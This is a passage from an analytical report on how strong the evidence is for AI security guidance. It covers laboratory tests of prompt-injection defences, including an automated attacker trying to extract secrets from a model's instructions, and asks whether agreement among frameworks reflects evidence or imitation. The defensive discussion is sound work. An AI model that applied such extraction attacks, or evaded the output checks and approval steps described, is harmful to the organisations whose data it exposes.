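Stricter review is possible in some parts of security. Before NIST chose its main encryption algorithms, it ran public competitions in which outside researchers spent years trying to break the candidates. An algorithm is the same wherever a company uses it, so such a test is worth the effort. The effect of advice such as "use guardrails" depends on the product, its settings and the application around it, so readers would learn much less from a single test before publication.

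The Cloud Security Alliance's research notes went out with less review than any other document in the table. The Alliance is open about this, and early notes can be useful when a new attack appears and a committee would need months to respond. But readers may drop the warning when they pass a note on. If a consultant's slide attributes a recommendation to the Cloud Security Alliance, the audience will probably assume the Alliance endorsed it.

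AI assistance is a smaller problem than the lack of review. OWASP's first LLM list also began with a ChatGPT draft, but hundreds of volunteers worked on it before publication. Language models can give plausible but wrong advice and cite references that don't exist, and a competent reviewer can catch both. Without review, each reader has to check the sources.

### A ladder of evidence

Review shows what informed people believe about a control. Other kinds of evidence show more directly what the control does, and they can be roughly ranked by how direct they are.

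| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Experienced people expect the control to help | They may all share the same mistake |
| Laboratory tests | The control stops attacks on a test system | Real attackers and real settings may differ |
| Incident records | How the control performed in actual attacks | Successful defences rarely enter the records |
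| Measured losses | Organisations with the control lose less than similar ones without it | The organisations may differ in other ways |

AI guidance mostly draws on the first two rungs. Comparing losses requires comparable records from many companies. Different kinds of evidence support the four controls that AI guidance recommends most often for prompt injection.

| Control | Strongest evidence | What is still missing |
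|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Laboratory tests, with poor results when filters work alone | How much they add to other controls |
| Output checks in ordinary code | Laboratory tests, with good results for a narrow task | Tests on information that is harder to recognise |
| Least privilege | Expert opinion and a strong argument from design, with loss data on a similar control for ordinary accounts | Loss data on AI agents |
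| Human approval | Expert opinion | How often busy people approve a harmful action |

The laboratory results come from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed three secrets in a model's instructions and tested nine set-ups, including one with no protection, against an automated attacker in more than 20,000 attempts. Their results support earlier researchers' general conclusion that defences that rely on the model often fail against attackers who adapt. This fits OWASP's 2026 advice to limit the damage when someone fools the model.

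An output check in ordinary code, which blocked any response containing text from the model's instructions, did much better. The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attempts. The check has an advantage over a model because persuasion doesn't work on a fixed rule.

But the test's design partly explains why it recorded zero leaks. The check blocks exact matches and the scoring looks for them too, so the scoring would have recorded few of the leaks that the check was likely to miss. Running more attempts wouldn't fix this. A better test would have people read a sample of the responses, or would measure whether the attacker ended up knowing the secret.

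The task also suited such a check, because a password or an access code is a fixed string that software can recognise. The mail assistant has to protect the meaning of confidential messages, which can be worded in any number of ways. Ordinary code can still check some things reliably, such as the recipient's address, and can block messages to unknown addresses without interpreting their contents.

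Some of the paper's data also show the other defences working better than its summary suggests. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret was worth 0.3, so the attacker had obtained fragments of the instructions but none of the secrets. Several imperfect layers gave useful protection in that run, although a longer or cleverer attack might have got further.

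Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems. The paper advises companies to restrict sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools like Swept AI's have validated the systems' safeguards, but its experiment doesn't test those tools. It also recommends keeping secrets out of the model's instructions where possible, which needs no product, because a model can't reveal an access code it never received.

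The experiment didn't test least privilege, and the argument for it rests on design. For a narrow claim, an argument from design can be more convincing than a laboratory result. It doesn't take 15,000 attempts to establish that an extension without a send function can't send mail. The argument fails if the assistant can send mail another way, such as through a system command, so the company has to check for other routes, and check again when someone adds a tool.

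The argument for human approval is weaker because approval depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. An employee who confirms dozens of harmless messages a day may approve the harmful one out of habit. The "always allow" buttons in many products are another reason to doubt that approval works. Deep and colleagues didn't test approval either. A useful test would mix harmless imitations of malicious requests into employees' normal work, vary the number of requests per day, and count how many of the imitations employees approve.

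### What happened to older controls at the top of the ladder

Ordinary cybersecurity has had longer to collect evidence, but it has the strongest kind for only a few controls. Woods and Böhme, who review research on cyber risk in *SoK*, warn that simple statistical links between security and harm can be spurious. They concluded in 2021 that the evidence couldn't yet show which measures effectively reduce harm.

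In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) looked for studies that compared real organisations' security measures with outcomes such as insurance claims or compromised systems. They found 18, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, was consistently the most effective measure. Installing security updates quickly came second.

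One of the 18 studies, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared companies' answers to a questionnaire with their later claims. A higher figure means a larger reduction in claims. The last column gives the closest analogy for an AI agent, which Marsh did not measure.

| Control | Marsh's figure | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off unneeded functions | 5.58 | Removing tools the agent doesn't need |
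| Privileged access management | 2.92 | Least privilege |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 | Logging the agent's tool calls |
| Cybersecurity training | 1.76 | Training the people who approve actions |
| E-mail filtering | 1.56 | Input filters |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | None |

The order agrees with OWASP's advice to put limits on a system before adding filters, but only weakly supports it. Marsh looked at each control separately, so the link between hardening systems and fewer claims may reflect how careful a company is in general. Attacks on ordinary accounts also differ from attacks that manipulate a model.

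Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, shows how much a result can change between rungs. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, but of the 11 controls Marsh tested, it had the smallest effect on claims. Both results may be right, because a company may protect most accounts but miss a few, its attackers may be more capable, or they may get in by another route. A guardrail that does well in a vendor's test could likewise prove disappointing across a company with dozens of agents.

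Tests on paper can overstate how well controls work even more. Woods and Seymour describe a study of Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme of basic controls, which checked 200 randomly chosen known software flaws against four imaginary companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that affected those companies. But the study assumed that the companies installed updates promptly, and real attackers don't choose flaws at random. A guardrail's score on a fixed list of old attacks has the same weakness.

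Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. They therefore doubt that rules requiring specific controls would do much to reduce risk. More actionable advice may not be enough either, because a company can follow a clear instruction exactly and then neglect the control. Advice could also cover upkeep. For the mail assistant, it could specify who reviews the approval settings, how often, and what they should do about permissions that employees have granted permanently.

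None of the studies was a randomised trial, and none of the industry reports was conventionally peer reviewed. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure from outside, such as a company's web servers, so a control that rarely appears in the studies may still work well. Vendors are unlikely to publish a study that makes their product look bad. The best results were for processes that a competent IT team can carry out without buying much, which is reassuring because the companies behind many of the studies had little to gain from that finding.

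The shortage of such evidence affects people who have to choose controls now. Indiana University's cybersecurity research centre (CACR) built an assessment programme for the state's local governments. According to its *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, the centre decided it couldn't adopt any existing control standard as a whole, and it gathered whatever systematic studies it could find to help decide what to include.

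AI controls will take longer to reach the top rung because losses are rare in any one year. Woods and Seymour cite a claims frequency of 0.12% across all the organisations in data from the insurer At-Bay. Suppose claims involving AI agents were equally common and human approval halved them. A study would then need about 39,000 companies with the control and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few insurers have that many customers who use agents, so for some years companies will have to choose AI controls based largely on laboratory tests and arguments from design.

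## Whether the claimed convergence reflects evidence or imitation

Some authors write that the AI security field has agreed on its main risks, while others complain that its guidance conflicts. Both can be right, because they are mostly discussing different things. Where the guidance does agree, much of the agreement comes from a few shared sources and authors, so it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent documents would provide.

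### Claims of agreement and complaints about conflict

In their study of AI insurance, Leung and colleagues write that the AI security literature "has converged on a small set of authoritative threat catalogs". They list MITRE ATLAS, Willison's lethal trifecta, and OWASP's top tens for LLM applications, agentic applications and agentic skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities). Three of the five come from OWASP, and in May 2026 the skills list was still an incubator project, OWASP's label for early work. Leung and colleagues make the claim in their review of earlier research and did not measure agreement. They also relied on the catalogues in their own work, taking 20 of their 55 threats directly from two of the OWASP lists.

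OWASP (2026) made a broader claim in June, in an advertisement for a conference talk on its AI Exchange guide. It called the guide the "closest publicly available alignment of global expert consensus", but didn't explain how it had measured consensus. Rob van der Veer, the guide's founder, was one of the speakers.

Two months earlier, van der Veer had led a meeting about how badly the field's guidance fits together. On 21 April 2026, at an invitation-only forum in Arlington, Virginia, seven organisations founded MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The founders were OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes widely used security benchmarks. MITRE, ISO and IEC were not among them.

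SANS Institute's announcement, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), describes a practitioner who consults ten publications from ten respected organisations and finds that no two define "AI risk" the same way. SANS doesn't name the publications, so this is probably an illustration and not a count. Rob T. Lee, its chief of research, says that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect, and SANS is well placed to hear such complaints because it is a training organisation.

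SANS, which sells training, also cites its own survey, in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. This figure doesn't show that conflicting guidance caused any of the breaches.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) makes a stronger complaint in *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), describing a mix of frameworks and recommendations "that often conflict". Neither announcement gives an example of two recommendations that a company couldn't follow at the same time. OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the project's public repository, warns that some teams combine incompatible approaches or give up on guidance, but it gives no example either.

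MOSAIC's plans are modest, and every participant remains independent. Its *Roadmap* includes shared definitions of basic terms, a common template in which each initiative describes its work, and a first joint topic, the identity of AI agents, with NIST as convenor. The founders had so far made only personal commitments, so they set 1 August 2026 as the target for a charter that their institutions would approve.

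In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, Van der Veer (2026) told OWASP's board that the project, which is meant to reduce duplication, would at worst produce a map of initiatives and a few issues to align on, such as terminology. At best, it would lead the field to speak with "one voice". He also asked the board to speed up its approval because he didn't want other organisations to start their own repositories.

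The founders describe MOSAIC in different ways. CIS calls it a coalition and Lee calls it a collective, while van der Veer told the board that it "is not a collective".

### What the claims are about

The claims and complaints concern different levels of convergence.

| Level | Claim or complaint | How much agreement there is |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | SANS: ten definitions of AI risk | Most authors use "prompt injection", but they mean different things by "control" and "excessive agency" |
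| Risks | Leung and colleagues: convergence on a few catalogues | The main risks recur, but authors group and rank them differently |
| Recommended controls | OWASP: expert consensus; CIS: conflicting recommendations | Many authors recommend least privilege and human approval, but they differ on the exact steps |
| Deployed controls | None | Most of the 21 agent products in one review limit access and ask for approval, but customers can loosen both |

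Leung and colleagues could be right about the catalogues even if SANS is right about the definitions. Suppose a mail assistant gives an employee the wrong meeting date. A security team that defines AI risk as any harm from an AI system would record the mistake, while a team that counts only attacks would ignore it. Both teams might still use OWASP's list and give the assistant the same permissions.

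Conversely, matching words can hide a disagreement. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares an ISO/IEC management standard, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. It criticises most crosswalks for matching controls while neglecting differences in the frameworks' legal status, whom they govern and what they count as a risk. A company could match every control in a voluntary framework to an article of the Act and still miss a legal duty. The paper says such a mapping "silently fails", because nothing in the table shows the gap.

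None of the claims is about deployed controls, which matter most to an attacker.

### Why organisations become alike

Organisations can converge without any evidence that the shared practice works. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), DiMaggio and Powell described how this happens through coercion, imitation and professional norms. They found it paradoxical that, as a new field develops, organisations that are each trying to change and improve become more alike. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell had noticed something similar in students, who changed from colourful clothes into muted business dress before job interviews.

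Coercion comes from an organisation that others depend on, such as a government or a large customer. In AI security, an insurer can require controls before it sells a policy, as AIUC does by tying its cover to an audit. Leung and colleagues cite Talesh's research on how cyber insurers act as de facto regulators when they turn disputed risks into conditions for cover. Ten insured companies may therefore all require approval before an agent sends mail only because they wanted the same insurance policy.

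Imitation is more likely when nobody is sure what works. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security recalls having hardly anything except OWASP's research to go on when he started work on agents. He told OWASP that it "continues to be the first stop" for security teams. Buyers face similar uncertainty about the many new alliances for AI security. Brian Gracely of Red Hat told CX Today in August 2026 that customers may ask, "Which one should we pick?" He expects the competition to improve their choices eventually. Until then, it is easy for them to choose the best-known name.

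Professional training spreads the same habits to people in different companies. Graduates of the same course may recommend the same control because they learned it there. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* lists both best practices for agents and professional credentials among one organisation's programmes. Northeastern University is helping to develop one of the credentials, TAISE. SANS also both trains practitioners and works on the guidance they use.

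These pressures can spread good advice as easily as bad. A small company that copies a well-informed one may do better than it would by deciding alone. But when a second company adopts a control because of these pressures, its decision adds little evidence that the control works.

### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow earlier choices regardless of their own information. It also calculates how often such cascades lead people to the wrong choice.

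Suppose companies decide one after another whether to buy an injection filter for their mail assistants. Before any testing, the filter is as likely to be worth buying as not. Each company runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each company can also see what earlier companies decided, but not their test results.

Company 1 follows its own test. Company 2 makes the same choice if its test agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two results cancel out. Suppose both companies buy the filter. Company 3 can infer that company 1's test result was good and that company 2's probably was too. Those two purchases put the chance that the filter is worth buying at 75%, and a bad result in company 3's own test lowers it only to 57%, so company 3 buys the filter whatever its test shows. Company 4 learns nothing from that purchase, so it faces the same decision as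 company 3 and buys too, as does every company after it, and even a thousand purchases would reflect at most two tests.

After the first two companies decide, there is a 59.5% chance that both are right, a 19.5% chance that both are wrong, and a 21% chance that they disagree. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two companies face the same odds. The chance that the group settles on the wrong choice is therefore 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

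That is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of a company that ignores everyone else. If 11 companies each ran a test and followed the majority result, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

| Accuracy of each private test | Wrong choice in a cascade | Wrong choice by a majority of 11 independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.03% |

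Eleven independent testers with 60% accuracy do about as well as a long line of copiers with 70% accuracy.

People outside the laboratory also follow earlier choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of patients waiting for a transplant who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

Writers of AI security guidance differ from the companies in the model in some helpful ways. Many of OWASP's voters judge the risks at about the same time, and writers often publish their reasons. According to the 2021 survey, if people can see earlier test results as well as earlier choices, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually gets the answer right. The percentages show why a buyer would learn much less from a list of adopters than from the adopters' test results, but because of these differences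 they are not an estimate of how often AI guidance is wrong.

Cascades are also fragile. In the example, if someone published one bad result from an equally accurate test, the next company to get a bad result of its own would stop buying. A requirement in an insurance contract wouldn't disappear so easily.

### Why ten documents may count as fewer than two

Authors can make the same mistake without copying each other, for example because they read the same incident reports. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), give their formula for *n* equally accurate sources. If any two of them have the same correlation *r*, the effective number of independent sources is

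*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With ten documents and a correlation of 0.6, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation | Ten documents count as | A hundred documents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent sources can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between documents, however many documents there are. At a correlation of 0.6, another 90 documents would add only about a tenth of an independent source. One document from a group with different data and different training would add much more.

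Nobody knows *r* for AI security guidance. To estimate it, researchers would need questions with known answers, such as how much each control reduces losses, so they could check whether different authors made the same errors. The field has hardly any such answers. The formula also applies to numerical estimates, whereas most guidance either recommends a control or leaves it out.

In other fields, Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 between 13 managers and sales staff who forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell. They cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore reasonable for an illustration, but it is not an estimate for AI security. Experts' answers can also be similar because they are all right, and only shared errors reduce the value of another opinion.

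*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* sorts its three sources into eight areas of governance. An earlier paper on transport systems, UGAF-ITS, had already sorted the same three sources into eight areas. The newer paper describes its areas as independently derived, which may well be true. But two teams that organise the same three documents are likely to end up with similar headings even if they work separately, so the match is weak evidence that the headings are the right ones.

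Agreement by itself is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels in which a total of 698 experts had estimated quantities whose true values were known or became known later. A panel's level of agreement didn't predict how well it did. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to do well on panels that were accurate overall and badly on inaccurate ones. So a reader who wants to use consensus as a sign of accuracy first needs some other reason to think the group is accurate.

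### Who takes part in 18 initiatives

Membership lists give some idea of how independent the groups are. In August, Zenity policy analyst Taylor Roberts compiled an inventory of 18 AI security initiatives (Zenity, 2026). Google and Microsoft each take part in ten, and Anthropic in eight. Seven of the initiatives work on AI agent security: CoSAI, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST, the benchmarking group MLCommons, the Open Secure AI Alliance, and TC260, a Chinese standards committee.

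These figures don't show how often the same companies belong to the same initiatives. Google and Microsoft are each in ten of the 18, so they must share at least two, though the true number may be much higher. Members also don't necessarily write an initiative's guidance, and many of the 18 don't mainly produce guidance. Some look for flaws in software or share information about threats, and Roberts puts only six in the category of shared frameworks, benchmarks and controls.

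Roberts also qualifies his conclusion, which is that a few companies "lead often, not that they're the only ones present". He finds their presence unsurprising because they run the models that most of these efforts exist to secure. The Open Secure AI Alliance excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but has more than 100 other companies. Several of the newest initiatives, including NIST's work on agent standards, had published no membership list, so Roberts couldn't tell how broad they were.

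Roberts leads Zenity's dealings with policymakers and standards bodies and argues for controls on agents while they run, according to the company's staff profile *Taylor Roberts*. Zenity sells such controls. It also sponsors CoSAI, one of the 18 initiatives, and has a seat on its governing board. Roberts therefore probably knows these groups well, but his employer could gain from the standards they write. Readers can check his counts wherever the membership lists are public.

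Roberts warns that the groups working on agents may produce incompatible standards, because no shared working group connects the six outside China. He doesn't mention MOSAIC in this argument, although four of the six helped found it in April and its first joint topic is agent identity. He may not count MOSAIC's shared GitHub page as a working group. But he proposes an industry-led body that would track who is doing what and point out duplication early, which sounds a lot like MOSAIC.

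The lack of coordination wastes effort and confuses buyers, but it has one advantage. If several groups working separately all decide that an agent should lose its send function after reading a stranger's message, their agreement is stronger evidence for that rule than a joint statement would be.

TC260 could be the most useful comparison. Roberts reports that Chinese companies and research institutes draft its standards, and that no formal or informal channel connects it to the other government-led efforts. If TC260 recommended the same controls as OWASP, that would be better evidence than finding them in another document from a group that Google and Microsoft both support. Its agreement still wouldn't be fully independent, because anyone in China can read OWASP's guidance for free.

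### What evidence and imitation each predict

Readers can look for four signs of whether convergence came from evidence or from imitation.

| Sign | If evidence produced the agreement | If imitation produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to new data | Authors change their advice when new data contradict it | Authors wait until a prominent document changes, then follow it |
| Recorded dissent | Authors explain where they differ and why | Differences are rare or unexplained |
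| Reused text | Authors describe the same finding in their own words, or test what they borrow | The same phrases recur, sometimes with the same mistakes |
| Shared authors | Separate people reach the same conclusion | The same people write several of the documents |

No single sign is decisive. If practitioners change their minds quickly when new data arrive, they are using evidence now, but their earlier agreement may still have come from imitation. Cascades are fragile, so a group that had been copying might also change its mind quickly.

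Matching text is most likely to have been copied when it includes an error, because two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Someone tracing copying in AI guidance could start with wrong citations and outdated risk numbers. Correct text is harder to interpret, since a committee may have tested a sentence thoroughly before keeping its wording.

### How the cases score

The scores below are rough judgements based on the public record. "Evidence" means the sign suggests that authors weighed the evidence independently, and "imitation" means it suggests that they drew on a common source, acknowledged or not.

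| Case | New data | Dissent | Reused text | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026 | Mixed | Evidence | Evidence | Mixed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Evidence | Unclear | Mixed | Mixed |
| Cisco's taxonomy | Unclear | Evidence | Imitation | Mixed |
| CoSAI Risk Map | Unclear | Unclear | Imitation | Imitation |
| ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 | Unclear | Unclear | Imitation | Imitation |

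OWASP's list is the best at reporting disagreement. The project published the gap between its vote and its incident data, and Invicti quotes its comment that "those disagreements taught us more than the agreements did". The project did less well at acting on the data. CyberSaint describes misinformation as a case where "the evidence outvoted the consensus", but that overstates the change. Misinformation rose only two places and stayed well below its rank in the incident records, and prompt injection didn't move.

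*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) also supports taking those records seriously. It reports that academics concentrate on new kinds of attack, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice, which fits the high count for misinformation. But if the study and OWASP drew on the same public databases, they share the same gaps, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

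A newly reported attack can become an ATLAS entry within weeks, and these entries are good evidence that the attacks are possible. But ATLAS took 14 entries from Zenity, whose staff helped write OWASP's list for agents, so agreement between ATLAS and OWASP on agents partly reflects one company's research.

Cisco borrowed names from both frameworks but openly disagreed with them. Chang and colleagues criticise ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks through images or sound, and the coordination of agents. They also object that it "relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios". This is a disagreement about what should count as evidence. A catalogue limited to documented attacks will miss new ones, but a catalogue of imagined attacks may include many that never happen. People who were only copying the frameworks would have little reason to raise the issue.

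The CoSAI Risk Map and Google's Secure AI Framework have the same origin. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) announced in September 2025 that Google had donated data from its framework, including the Risk Map. The coalition promised to keep updating the map, so the two may differ more as other members revise it. Until then, a risk that appears in both reflects a single judgement.

The two formal standards are harder to score because so much of the process is confidential, and national experts may have challenged every borrowed sentence. But volunteers from the OWASP AI Exchange contributed to both, van der Veer works on both, and prEN 18282 takes its definition of data poisoning largely from the ISO draft. The Exchange also says it collaborates and aligns with ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, NIST, MITRE, CoSAI, SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance. Because this alignment is deliberate, agreement between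 its guide and theirs doesn't independently confirm the advice.

Product makers don't fit easily into the table because they rarely publish their reasons for choosing a control.

### When copying is useful

People who reuse text can reasonably argue that shared wording is often the purpose of the work. OWASP says in the AI Exchange's charter that alignment is crucial to prevent "confusion and ignorance", which can lead to harm. If a security team, a supplier and an auditor all mean the same thing by "prompt injection", they can discuss a mail assistant without first arguing about terms.

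This defence is convincing for vocabulary. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conventions such as driving on one side of the road, which people have good reason to follow once others do. The choice between "hidden context exposure" and "system prompt leakage" is also largely a matter of convention, so writers don't need independent studies to settle on a name.

The defence is weaker for factual claims, such as which attacks are common or how well a filter works. Copying can spread mistakes in these claims, and shared vocabulary makes that easier. CrowdStrike recommends OWASP's list because it lets different teams evaluate risk "using the same language and assumptions". Shared language helps the teams communicate, but if they also share a wrong assumption, none of them is likely to notice it.

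Independence matters more for claims about how people behave, such as whether employees will notice a malicious message before they approve it, than for advice whose reasoning a reader can check, such as removing a send function.

MOSAIC could therefore standardise terms while keeping each member's judgements separate. Before the eight participating initiatives discuss the security of agents, each could write down which controls it recommends, how confident it is and what evidence it has. MOSAIC could then publish all the answers, including the disagreements. Practitioners would still get common definitions, and they could see how many initiatives had reached a recommendation before hearing from the others, which they couldn't learn from a joint statement written after discussion.
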